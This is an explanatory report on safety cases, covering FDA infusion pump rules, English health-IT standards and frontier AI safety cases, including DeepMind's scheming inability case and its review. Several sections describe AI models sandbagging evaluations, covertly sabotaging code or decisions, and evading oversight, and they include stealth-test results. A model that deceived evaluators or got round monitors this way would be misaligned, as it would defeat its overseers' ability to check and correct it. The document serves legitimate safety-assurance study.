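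### 56,000 reports in five years

Infusion pumps deliver drugs or liquid food to a patient at a programmed rate. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period. The FDA put 14 of these recalls in Class I, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. It put another 70 in Class II, for devices whose harm is likely to be temporary or whose chance of causing serious harm is remote.

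American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million pumps in 2006, so there was roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. This rate is only a crude guide to safety, because a report does not prove that the pump was at fault and many failures go unreported.

The FDA saw software defects, confusing screens and broken parts in pumps from many manufacturers. In some pumps, the software occasionally registered one key press as two, a fault called "key bounce". A nurse who typed 10 millilitres an hour could set the pump to 100. The FDA concluded that better design and testing could have prevented many of the failures, and that dealing with them one at a time had not worked. On 30 April 2010, a week after publishing draft guidance on safety cases, it told Baxter Healthcare to recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States, as Medical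 Device Network reported.

### What the 2014 guidance asks for

Most infusion pumps reach the US market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer must show that its pump is as safe and effective as a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that manufacturers organise this submission as a safety case.

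The top claim must concern the safety of a specific pump, and the manufacturer has to say who will use it and under what conditions. A pump for home use therefore needs a different case from one for trained nurses. The manufacturer then argues that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards:

| Hazard | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| Delivery error, such as the wrong dose, time or patient | A stuck key enters the wrong dose |
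| Incorrect therapy | A nurse loads the wrong drug |
| Biological or chemical contamination | Staff do not clean the pump properly |
| Traumatic injury, such as a burn, a shock or air in the blood | The line still contains air when the infusion starts |

The FDA lists dozens of other possible causes, including pets that damage the pump, and expects manufacturers to look for more. For each test, they should state in advance what counts as a pass and explain how the tested unit relates to the finished pump. They should also analyse all the software without running it. If they leave a known bug, they should explain why it cannot cause harm and check for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

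The FDA also recommends a "confidence case", a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. In the hypothetical morphine pump's safety case, the completeness of that list was only an assumption, and probably the weakest part of the case.

In 2010 the FDA planned to turn the guidance into a regulation. The final version is only a recommendation, and the Federal Register notice (2014) allows any other approach that satisfies the law. A manufacturer that submits no safety case still has to persuade the FDA, which can refuse clearance.

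The legal test, however, is still whether a new pump is no worse than an existing one, the predicate, which is a low standard if the predicate is mediocre. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to show that its plant is safe enough. The guidance goes further than the legal test by calling for an argument that the new pump "adequately addresses" its own hazards.

### A published case for an imaginary pump

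Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, wrote part of a safety case for an imaginary pump, with help from FDA staff. They worked out only the part about programming the pump. One branch deals with key bounce, and in shortened form it looks like this:

```
C1  The pump is safe for use on patients
    C2  Hazards from unsafe programming are mitigated
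        C3  The pump is accurately programmed
            C4  The values entered are those the user intended
                C6  Entry errors caused by keypad design are mitigated
                    C10  The keypad design mitigates bounce
                         Ev5  Design document, with a safety case for bounce
                         Ev7  Tests of keypad, hardware and software
                         C11  Problems traced to bounce are absent or
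                              acceptably rare
                              Ev6  Error logs
```

The design document might explain that the software ignores a second signal from the same key if it arrives within a few thousandths of a second of the first. Tests can show whether this works on new keypads, but the evidence that it works on wards, where keys wear out and get dirty, has to come from the error logs.

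The logs are the weakest evidence. A new pump has none, so its maker would have to rely on logs from an older model with the same keypad. Logs can also miss the fault, because a nurse who sees an extra zero will probably delete it and assume she pressed the key twice. "Acceptably rare" also means little without a number, which a real manufacturer would have to supply and defend.

In another branch of the case, a second protection is that the pump compares the programmed values with a library of safe limits for each drug, which a tenfold error would often exceed. But the FDA's list of causes includes staff bypassing these limits because the warnings appear too often.

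Weinstock and Goodenough also explain why a case should start from hazards instead of requirements. Suppose a pump must sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out. Tests with old and new batteries can show that the pump meets this requirement, but not that a nurse will hear the alarm or can reach the pump within 10 minutes. Similarly, showing that MCAS on the 737 MAX met its requirements did not show that pilots would respond to a malfunction in time.

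### What reviewers found and manufacturers complained of

Manufacturers' first safety cases disappointed the FDA. In August 2010, The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported that they had "not been particularly successful". In April 2011, the head of the branch that reviewed pumps said that preparing safety cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

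Outsiders cannot easily judge the safety cases, because trade secrets and confidential commercial information in a 510(k) are exempt from disclosure. The FDA's 2014 guidance gives some clues to what the cases lacked. Drawing on its experience of reviewing them, the agency advised manufacturers to justify their pass marks and to trace every hazardous situation to a control tested in the final design.

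The FDA ran a pilot with 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. According to a later FDA web page, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the agency cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but its review time did not change significantly. These results are weak evidence about patient safety, since more clearances could reflect safer pumps or just better-organised submissions. The FDA also inspected all 20 registered pump makers from November 2011, so it would be hard to attribute even a later fall in injuries to safety cases.

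Manufacturers complained most about the work involved. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement of the expected paperwork, gives the competing estimates:

| Source of estimate | Time per safety case |
|---|---|
| FDA | 112 hours |
| A commenter, for an experienced team | 560 hours, or 10 for each of 56 hazards |
| Another commenter's survey of manufacturers | 12.83 person-months on average, 36 at most |

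At 160 hours a month, the survey average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's figure. The agency declined to adjust its estimate, partly because the commenter had not said how many hours were in a person-month. That reply is weak, because the two figures would match only if a month had fewer than nine working hours. Its better reply was that existing rules already required most of the hazard analysis and testing, so only the extra work of writing the argument should count. Even the survey average is far less than the 250 person-years spent on Sizewell B's software.

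### Why most devices still rely on ISO 14971

Most device makers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare each risk with limits set in advance. If a risk is too high, they reduce it, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by adding a warning. They then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the medical benefits, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

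The records go into a risk management file. For key bounce, the file might list the hazard (an overdose), the control (software that ignores the second signal) and the test report. A reviewer can see that the maker tested the control, but may not find an argument that the test was hard enough or resembled use on a ward. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues criticize medical-device standards more broadly, because they often describe how to develop a product instead of what the finished product must achieve.

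This overlap is probably the main reason safety cases did not spread. Manufacturers already had a file containing much of the same information, and the FDA encouraged pump makers to reuse it. The agency also had thousands of reports about infusion pumps, which it could use to compile a detailed list of hazards. To extend safety cases to ventilators, pacemakers and every other kind of device, it would need to repeat that work without evidence from the pilot that patients would benefit. Since February 2026 the FDA's general quality rules have incorporated another international standard, ISO 13485, which refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 for risk management.

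### Reports, recalls and changes after sale

American regulations set deadlines for reporting problems with any device on the market, whether or not it has a safety case:

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 calendar days after learning of it |
| Manufacturer | A reportable event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
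| Hospital | A death, to the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury, normally to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | A repair or recall intended to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting it |

The duty to report malfunctions matters most for a safety case, because malfunction reports can reveal a false claim before anyone is hurt. The FDA uses these reports to check the arguments in safety cases for new pumps. AI companies have only recently been legally required to report serious incidents, so their reviewers have far fewer past reports to use.

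Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a change qualifies, but the FDA expects that most changes to pumps will. British nuclear operators must likewise justify modifications to an existing plant.

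### AI updates approved in advance

A company that retrains an AI model every few months could spend much of its time preparing new submissions. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without another submission. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

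The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans and wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The company specifies the data it will collect, how it will retrain the model, and how accurate the new version must be on scans kept out of training. It also considers whether the update could make the software worse on older scanners. If the new version fails the test, the company cannot release it under the plan.

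The company cannot use the plan to turn its stroke detector into a tumour detector, because the intended use must stay the same. A later device must also be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, without the changes made under the plan. Otherwise small, unreviewed declines could add up and lower the standard for the next product.

These plans depend on a narrow purpose and a measurable standard of performance. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to list in advance what retraining might change, since unplanned new abilities can appear.

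### England's clinical safety cases

England's health service asks for safety cases for a much wider range of products, including electronic patient records. A standard called DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of health software to keep a log of hazards, write a clinical safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer. A companion standard, DCB0160, gives similar duties to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. *Safety Cases for Medical Devices and Health IT* (Sujan, Koornneef and colleagues, 2013) argued for involving healthcare organisations in this way. The hospital knows things the manufacturer may not, such as whether its staff have had training and which other systems the software must work with.

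According to the consultancy 8fold Governance, DCB0129 was developed from an earlier version of ISO 14971, so a safety case can be built on the same risk management process. The consultancy complains that manufacturers who already follow ISO 14971 have to duplicate work, and it would like their existing file to form the core of the submission in England.

Independent review of safety cases varies. In one national programme, NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires its own safety group to review and sign off the case before it authorises release. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that participants in its 11 focus groups in 2025 consistently said the means of enforcing the standards were too weak. They also identified AI as a major gap.

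Since July 2025 health bodies can have a legal duty to comply with information standards, where previously they only had to "have regard to" them. Parliament extended that duty to IT suppliers with effect from February 2026. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018 and still carry the weaker duty, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. NHS England consulted on those revisions from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*.

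## The UK AI Security Institute's template and the assurance engineers' objections

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier AI models in 2024. They had no regulator to satisfy and no record of accidents like those behind the nuclear, aviation and infusion pump rules. An early template came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body then called the AI Safety Institute. A developer can use it to argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Assurance engineers have since objected that work of this kind uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method.

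### The first proposals

In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds:

| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards |
| Control | The model could not cause one with the existing safeguards around it |
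| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. Inability is the simplest claim to defend, because the intentions of a model or its users hardly matter if the model cannot do the damage. A trustworthiness argument is much harder, because the developer has to rule out that the model is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. They thought this would probably require fundamental advances in research. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and applicability to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

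They gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during a period of deployment. Buhl and colleagues, in a sketch published later that year, set the limit at 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. ONR happens to use the same figure as its regulatory focus level for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more. Both AI figures were only illustrations, but they differ by a factor of 10,000 for periods that could be similar, so the field had not agreed on what counted as safe enough. Buhl and colleagues also said they did not claim their sketch was sound, even for near-future models.

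### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument in detail, using claims-arguments-evidence notation. In shortened form it looks like this:

```
C1.1  Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk
    C2.1  The model would not help attackers with conventional attacks
        C3.1  It cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level
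              at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure
            C4.1  It stays below the threshold on tasks of finding flaws
                C7.1  Test results in a given set-up
                C7.x  Testers drew out the model's full ability
            C4.2  It stays below the threshold on tasks of exploiting flaws
            C4.x  The tasks and thresholds are adequate
    C2.2  The model poses no risk of novel attacks
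        E2.1  Evidence of monitoring for new kinds of attack
        E2.2  Plan for revising the safety case
        E2.3  Plan for taking the model offline
```

The template's top claim sets no numerical risk limit. Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reliably evaluate such a limit for frontier AI, and that attaching test scores to one would suggest a rigour the field did not have. They left others to decide which risks are acceptable, given the benefits.

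The argument then divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones that AI might make possible. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In C3.1, the attacker has technical skills but no training in cybersecurity, and the AI model must not raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

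The developer should test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. This is plausible for people, who usually learn simple skills first, but an AI model can do well at tasks experts find hard while failing at ones beginners find easy. The developer therefore needs evidence that the tasks people find harder are also harder for the model.

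Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. The template suggests capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can score these exercises. To set the threshold, researchers would ideally measure how well non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. But study volunteers may try less hard than criminals, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model fails.

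The test set-up also matters. People can attempt the tasks with the model's help, or the model can work as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. A skilled attacker could build such an agent, and it might do better than the attacker would by consulting the model.

A low score supports C4.1 only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. They should give it tools, improve the prompts and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of the task, until more effort brings little improvement. They also have to consider "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be able to do this. They suggested fine-tuning as a check, but acknowledged that it might fail to reveal a hidden ability.

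The developer also has to claim at several levels that a list is complete. The template leaves some of these claims as unsupported assumptions, including the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

### When models stop being weak

By 2026 the central premise was failing for the strongest models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded that inability arguments would probably stop being viable for these models. They cited an incident that year involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI agent had shown stealth and awareness of its situation.

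The template still gives the right result if a developer applies it honestly to a strong model. The model would pass the apprentice threshold, so C3.1 would fail. But the developer would then have no safety case, because an inability argument does not take safeguards into account. It would need a control or trustworthiness argument instead, as Clymer and colleagues had predicted. The template remains useful for weaker models.

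### What the York engineers object to

In July 2026 Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, published a critique of AI safety cases in general, with the cyber template as one example. They complain that AI researchers begin the safety argument at deployment. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it can release the model. Aircraft engineers justify calling an engine safe by citing both its test results and the design decisions that made an accident less likely. An AI developer could likewise explain what it removed from the training data and why it chose one training method over another.

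The assessment of Sizewell B's software supports this objection, because independent checks could not replace evidence that the developers had built it well. The template mostly covers checks on the finished model. That is partly defensible for an inability argument, because a model that cannot find software flaws is safe in that respect however the developer trained it. But testers can only try a sample of tasks, and knowing what went into the model would help them judge how it would perform on the others.

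Feakins and colleagues also object that C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. They are right, and adding a sentence of argument would not fix the problem, because all three items of evidence describe how the developer would react to a new kind of attack. A quick reaction can limit the damage, but it cannot show that the model "poses no risk".

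*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supplies some of the missing argument by adding a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day allowed for detection. The claim is specific enough to test, but this also makes its weakness obvious, since an attack could do its harm within a day. Goemans and colleagues had listed that possibility as a defeater, along with developers' strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and left both for a full safety case to answer. Taking a model offline also does little if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy.

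The third complaint is that AI researchers usually start from a few catastrophes, while safety engineers try to list everything that could cause harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. A focus on catastrophe leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

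Their own example does not go much further. It is a GSN diagram whose top goal is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events, one in which the model helps with weapons of mass destruction and one in which it hides its true aims. It does show how to argue for safety across development, deployment and the period afterwards.

They also propose the ALARP principle for cases where even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the severity seem infinite. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP does not solve the problem unless a developer first puts a finite value on extinction or society sets a limit on its probability.

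Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both point to the use of safety cases in dangerous industries as a reason to use them for AI. Feakins and colleagues' most general objection is that this record no longer supports AI researchers' work if they leave out the techniques those industries use. This is a fair criticism of the appeal to experience, but Buhl and colleagues also argue that writing out an argument exposes gaps in it. That could be true even if a nuclear engineer would not recognise the document as a safety case. The record itself is also unproven, as Habli and colleagues admit.

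### The BIG argument and simpler guards

Habli and colleagues propose an alternative, the BIG argument, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as fairness and people's freedom to choose. "Integrated" means connecting the technical argument to the setting in which people use the system. "Grounded" means keeping established practices such as hazard analysis. Their example is a system that recommends sepsis treatments. If doctors identify a danger in giving a patient with high blood pressure a drug that raises it further, the engineers should penalise that recommendation in training, and the safety case should link the penalty to the danger.

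The whole argument has four parts, covering ethics, the wider system, any single-purpose AI model, and any general-purpose model. Most work on frontier AI safety cases addresses only the last part. Habli and colleagues object that this work treats a dangerous capability as something a model has by itself. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon causes no deaths unless someone wants to make one and can get the materials, so the analysis has to include those people and their access to materials.

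The BIG argument is easiest to apply in a hospital, where the developer knows who will use the system and for what. The developer of a general chatbot has millions of users and no list of who they are or what they will use it for. For the part of the argument that covers general-purpose AI, Habli and colleagues refer to the early templates and example cases from AI researchers, so their proposal includes that work in a larger argument rather than replacing it.

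Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI developers could supply the conditions under which their models are safe, leaving the companies that build those models into products to argue that the whole product is safe. Makers of components for cars and railways already supply such conditions, but Barrett and colleagues say that AI developers currently do not.

Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer and one of that paper's authors, and John Rushby, a computer scientist, have argued for what they call a dependability perspective, which Goemans and colleagues describe as using simpler systems to oversee and guard the AI. Sizewell B's designers similarly backed up the computerised protection system with a simple one. The approach works best where a simple device can block the harm, for example by enforcing a fixed limit on a robot arm's force. It is harder to see what simple device could recognise dangerous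 advice in a conversation.

### Replies from AI researchers

AI researchers mostly reply that the science is too young for the full method. UK AISI says it is not yet possible to build full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. Goemans and colleagues found that the older literature offered a foundation but did not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote the template, and colleagues published a list of open problems that included which notation to use and what the top claim should be.

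Another reply is that some industrial methods assume a system that people understand. An engineer can draw a fault tree for a pump because its parts fail in known ways, but nobody can yet divide a large neural network into such parts. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI, including formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification.

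This reply explains why a developer cannot copy Sizewell B's evidence, but it does not excuse every omission. A company can record its training decisions, keep a list of hazards and name the person who accepts the residual risk without knowing how the model works.

The two sides are also closer than the dispute suggests. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton's group does discuss steps taken during development, and proposes a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The York researchers think separate cases would miss how the stages affect one another. They also read Hilton's group as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue the opposite, since a more dangerous system needs a more careful organisation. The Nimrod and 737 MAX accidents support their view, because people inside the organisations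 had the relevant information and did not act on it.

### Does writing a case distort judgement?

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson made a similar point about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that developing a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI versions. But an engineer who spends years collecting evidence to argue that a system is safe may still judge it too kindly, and searching for defeaters addresses that worry more directly.

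The problem may get worse as companies use AI to write safety cases. Barrett and colleagues warn that a generated safety case can look coherent even if nobody understands it. They propose that whoever approves a system should write a "personal understanding statement" setting out what they can explain and where they are relying on someone else. One of their suggested tests is to plant errors in a document and see whether the reader finds them. A test like this would have caught the adviser who approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it. Barrett and colleagues did not try the tests on anyone.

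### Why doubts compound

Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in the template as simply true or false. They suggest that later researchers attach a probability to each claim and calculate confidence in the whole. Suppose that the top claim depends on four independent steps and that a reviewer is 95% confident in each. Confidence in the top claim is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8145,

or about 81%. With ten such steps it falls to 60%.

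*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates confidence in the branch of the template about novel attacks. Seven judgments have to hold, three about evidence and four about the reasoning that connects the claims. As an illustration, the researchers chose confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence. These multiply to 43%, and the other four judgments reduced the result to 20%. When the researchers added the doubts instead, the total exceeded 100%, which left no confidence. To reach 95% by either method, each judgment would need about 99.3% confidence.

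One reason to distrust such totals is that multiplication assumes the doubts are independent, but one bad test method can undermine several claims at once. Both methods also ignore backup evidence, and they often produce a lower figure when an author splits one vague claim into five precise ones, even though the split makes the case easier to check.

The starting numbers are also uncertain. The same researchers tried using language models as a panel of experts, which makes the estimates reproducible but not necessarily correct. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that reliable absolute figures may often be unattainable.

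### What Assurance 2.0 does instead

Bloomfield and Rushby set out their own method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that they later argued that no single measurement can capture confidence. They instead examine a safety case from three perspectives.

From the positive perspective, a reviewer checks the logic before considering probabilities. Each step needs a "side-claim" that explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the one above. In the cyber template, a side-claim would have to explain why low scores on practice exercises show that a model cannot help attack a power station.

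The negative perspective is the search for defeaters. Assurance 2.0 handles them with a strict rule, whereas GSN relies on expert judgment. If a reviewer can neither refute nor confirm a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one.

The last perspective covers residual doubts, which someone has to assess and accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to include a method for assessing the risk from a residual doubt. Assessing that risk is difficult for novel cyberattacks because nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has thought of. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack.

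Assurance 2.0 still allows probabilities, but only after the argument has passed a check of its logic. Reviewers have since applied the method to Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims.

A simpler scheme counts defeaters. If a reviewer finds eight and the author resolves six, confidence is written as 6|8. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the scheme does not define how much confidence should rise when the author resolves one. The count also weights every defeater equally, so the Nimrod's hot duct would have counted the same as a trivial fault.

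### A target of 1 in 10,000

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues published a worked example about RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. The company wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

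The safety case divides this allowance between human malice, mistakes by the agent and scheming by the agent:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The sum is correct, but it only divides up the target and does not show that RobotCorp can meet it. The claim about scheming through the robots' software then uses the full 1 in 40,000 allowance, although that allowance also has to cover any harm the agent does directly to the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet divided the allowance between the two.

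No one derived the 1 in 10,000 figure either. Barrett and colleagues record this, along with the lack of any assessment of confidence in the claim, as an open defeater and rate it as moderate. That rating seems too low. On their sample form for the decision-maker, the entry for how well that person understands the derivation is "Not at all", and they state on the form that the decision depends on it. The airliner limit of one in a billion also rests on a round assumption, but an engineer can trace it back to a target accident rate.

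The missing confidence level matters even more. If RobotCorp were 99% confident in its claim, the worst-case formula from the pump example would put the risk at about 1 in 99, roughly a hundred times the target.

The example was only a 12-week trial of a method, and most of the evidence was still "to be gathered". The method did narrow the team's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence.

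### Keeping a safety case up to date

A model's abilities can change after its developer has written the safety case, because users find better prompts and build new tools around the model. A "dynamic" safety case is one that people update as the system and its surroundings change. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch expires under set conditions. It allows for a year of improvements from better prompts and tools, and for a certain amount of extra training, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds either allowance. Clymer and colleagues would have auditors monitor the case continuously and withdraw approval if new evidence defeated the case.

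RobotCorp's rule is more immediate. After any change to the model, its permissions or the software around it, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its checks. This works like a nuclear operating limit, except that RobotCorp enforces it on itself.

Such rules depend on someone deciding in advance what should prompt a review. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for continuous updating for this reason, and because they do not cope with changes in context. Its review of 46 papers also found that engineers poorly document defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case, so a later reviewer may not know why someone dismissed one. It proposes a standard card that records who raised the doubt, why it mattered and what should reopen it.

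A developer can set a trigger for a higher test score, but not for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Inspections at fixed intervals can find some of the problems that triggers miss. At Hunterston B, a planned inspection revealed the induced cracking that EDF's forecasts had left out.

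## Google DeepMind's scheming case and its outside review

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that the public was already using. It dealt with scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. A scheming model might do its assigned work well for months while secretly weakening the company's code. Unlike the cyber template, which covers harm that a person does with a model's help, this safety case covers harm that the model does on its own initiative.

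*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praised the argument for its clarity but concluded that it did not justify its main claim.

### Two skills a schemer would need

Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the aims its developers wanted, which is a much harder problem. They supposed that it might not, and argued that it lacked the skills to do severe harm anyway. One skill is stealth, the ability to get around oversight. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own situation. In shortened form, the argument looks like this:

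```
C1  The model could not cause severe harm in this deployment,
    even if it was misaligned
    C2  To cause severe harm, it would need both skills
        C3  It would need stealth at the level of the best humans
            C4  People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm
            C5  Oversight of the model will be at least as strong
            C6  The model is enough like a person for the comparison to hold
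        C7  It would need at least basic situational awareness
            Evidence: expert consensus
    C8  It lacks at least one of the two skills
        C9  It lacks stealth at the level of the best humans
            Evidence: it does worse than people on stealth tests
        C10 It lacks basic situational awareness
            Evidence: it fails tests of situational awareness
```

C3 depends on an analogy with employees. Phuong and colleagues wrote that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those few to succeed. They considered sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

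If C2 is true, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two skills, so the second set of tests serves as a backup. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the doubts are independent, the chance that it has both skills is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and confidence in C8 is 96%. Sizewell B's designers multiplied the failure rates of two protection systems in the same way, which also requires the failures to be independent. A model that deliberately did badly on both sets of tests would defeat both halves of the argument. If there is a 10% chance of that, confidence in C8 cannot exceed 90%.

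DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but C5 is about safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, an inability argument must hold even without safeguards, so this one is partly a control argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noticed the confusion on first reading and listed it among the points they would have pursued with more time.

### Sixteen tests

Phuong and colleagues used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one situational awareness test, the model has a task that needs a long answer, but its settings allow only very short ones, so it has to notice this and change them. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious aim without raising suspicion. One of them gives it a customer support job in which breaking the rules saves time, while a second system checks occasionally.

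DeepMind later ran the same tests on the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives these totals, based on 50 attempts:

| Skill | Tests solved by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth | 1 of 4 |

The report describes these results as broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. It gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another, without explaining the difference.

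Phuong and colleagues compared the model with only a few people. They said these baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". In the decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. These rates hardly suggest inability, though they may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

### What DeepMind's own policy requires

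When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, the current version of DeepMind's frontier safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, was two months old. It defined a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities are acceptably low (Google DeepMind, 2025). It required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before the model's general release.

The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps that basic design. DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches one, DeepMind must write a safety case to supplement its assessment of the residual risk. An internal "governance function" then decides whether that risk is acceptable. For misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, it must decide before external release. For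 risks from automated AI research, it must also decide before high-risk use inside the company.

The policy sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. When judging misuse risk, DeepMind may also consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This comparison has the same weakness as the FDA's comparison of a new pump with an older one. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports several of the 2026 changes but criticizes the policy for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

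If a model reaches none of the levels, DeepMind deems its risk acceptable and requires no safety case. The policy requires one only after a model has become dangerous enough, whereas Phuong and colleagues argued that their model had not. The 2026 version also puts stealth and situational awareness in a lower tier of "tracked" levels. A model that reaches that level needs periodic assessments of its residual risk, but no safety case.

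It is unclear whether the scheming case influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google launched the model in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a breach of its public commitments, as Fortune (2025) reported. The safety case appeared in May, and the model card cited it in June, but DeepMind could have finished the analysis before the launch. The safety case's scope is a stronger reason for doubt than these dates, because it covered only "internal deployment" and so could not by itself have justified a public release.

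### Four person-months of review

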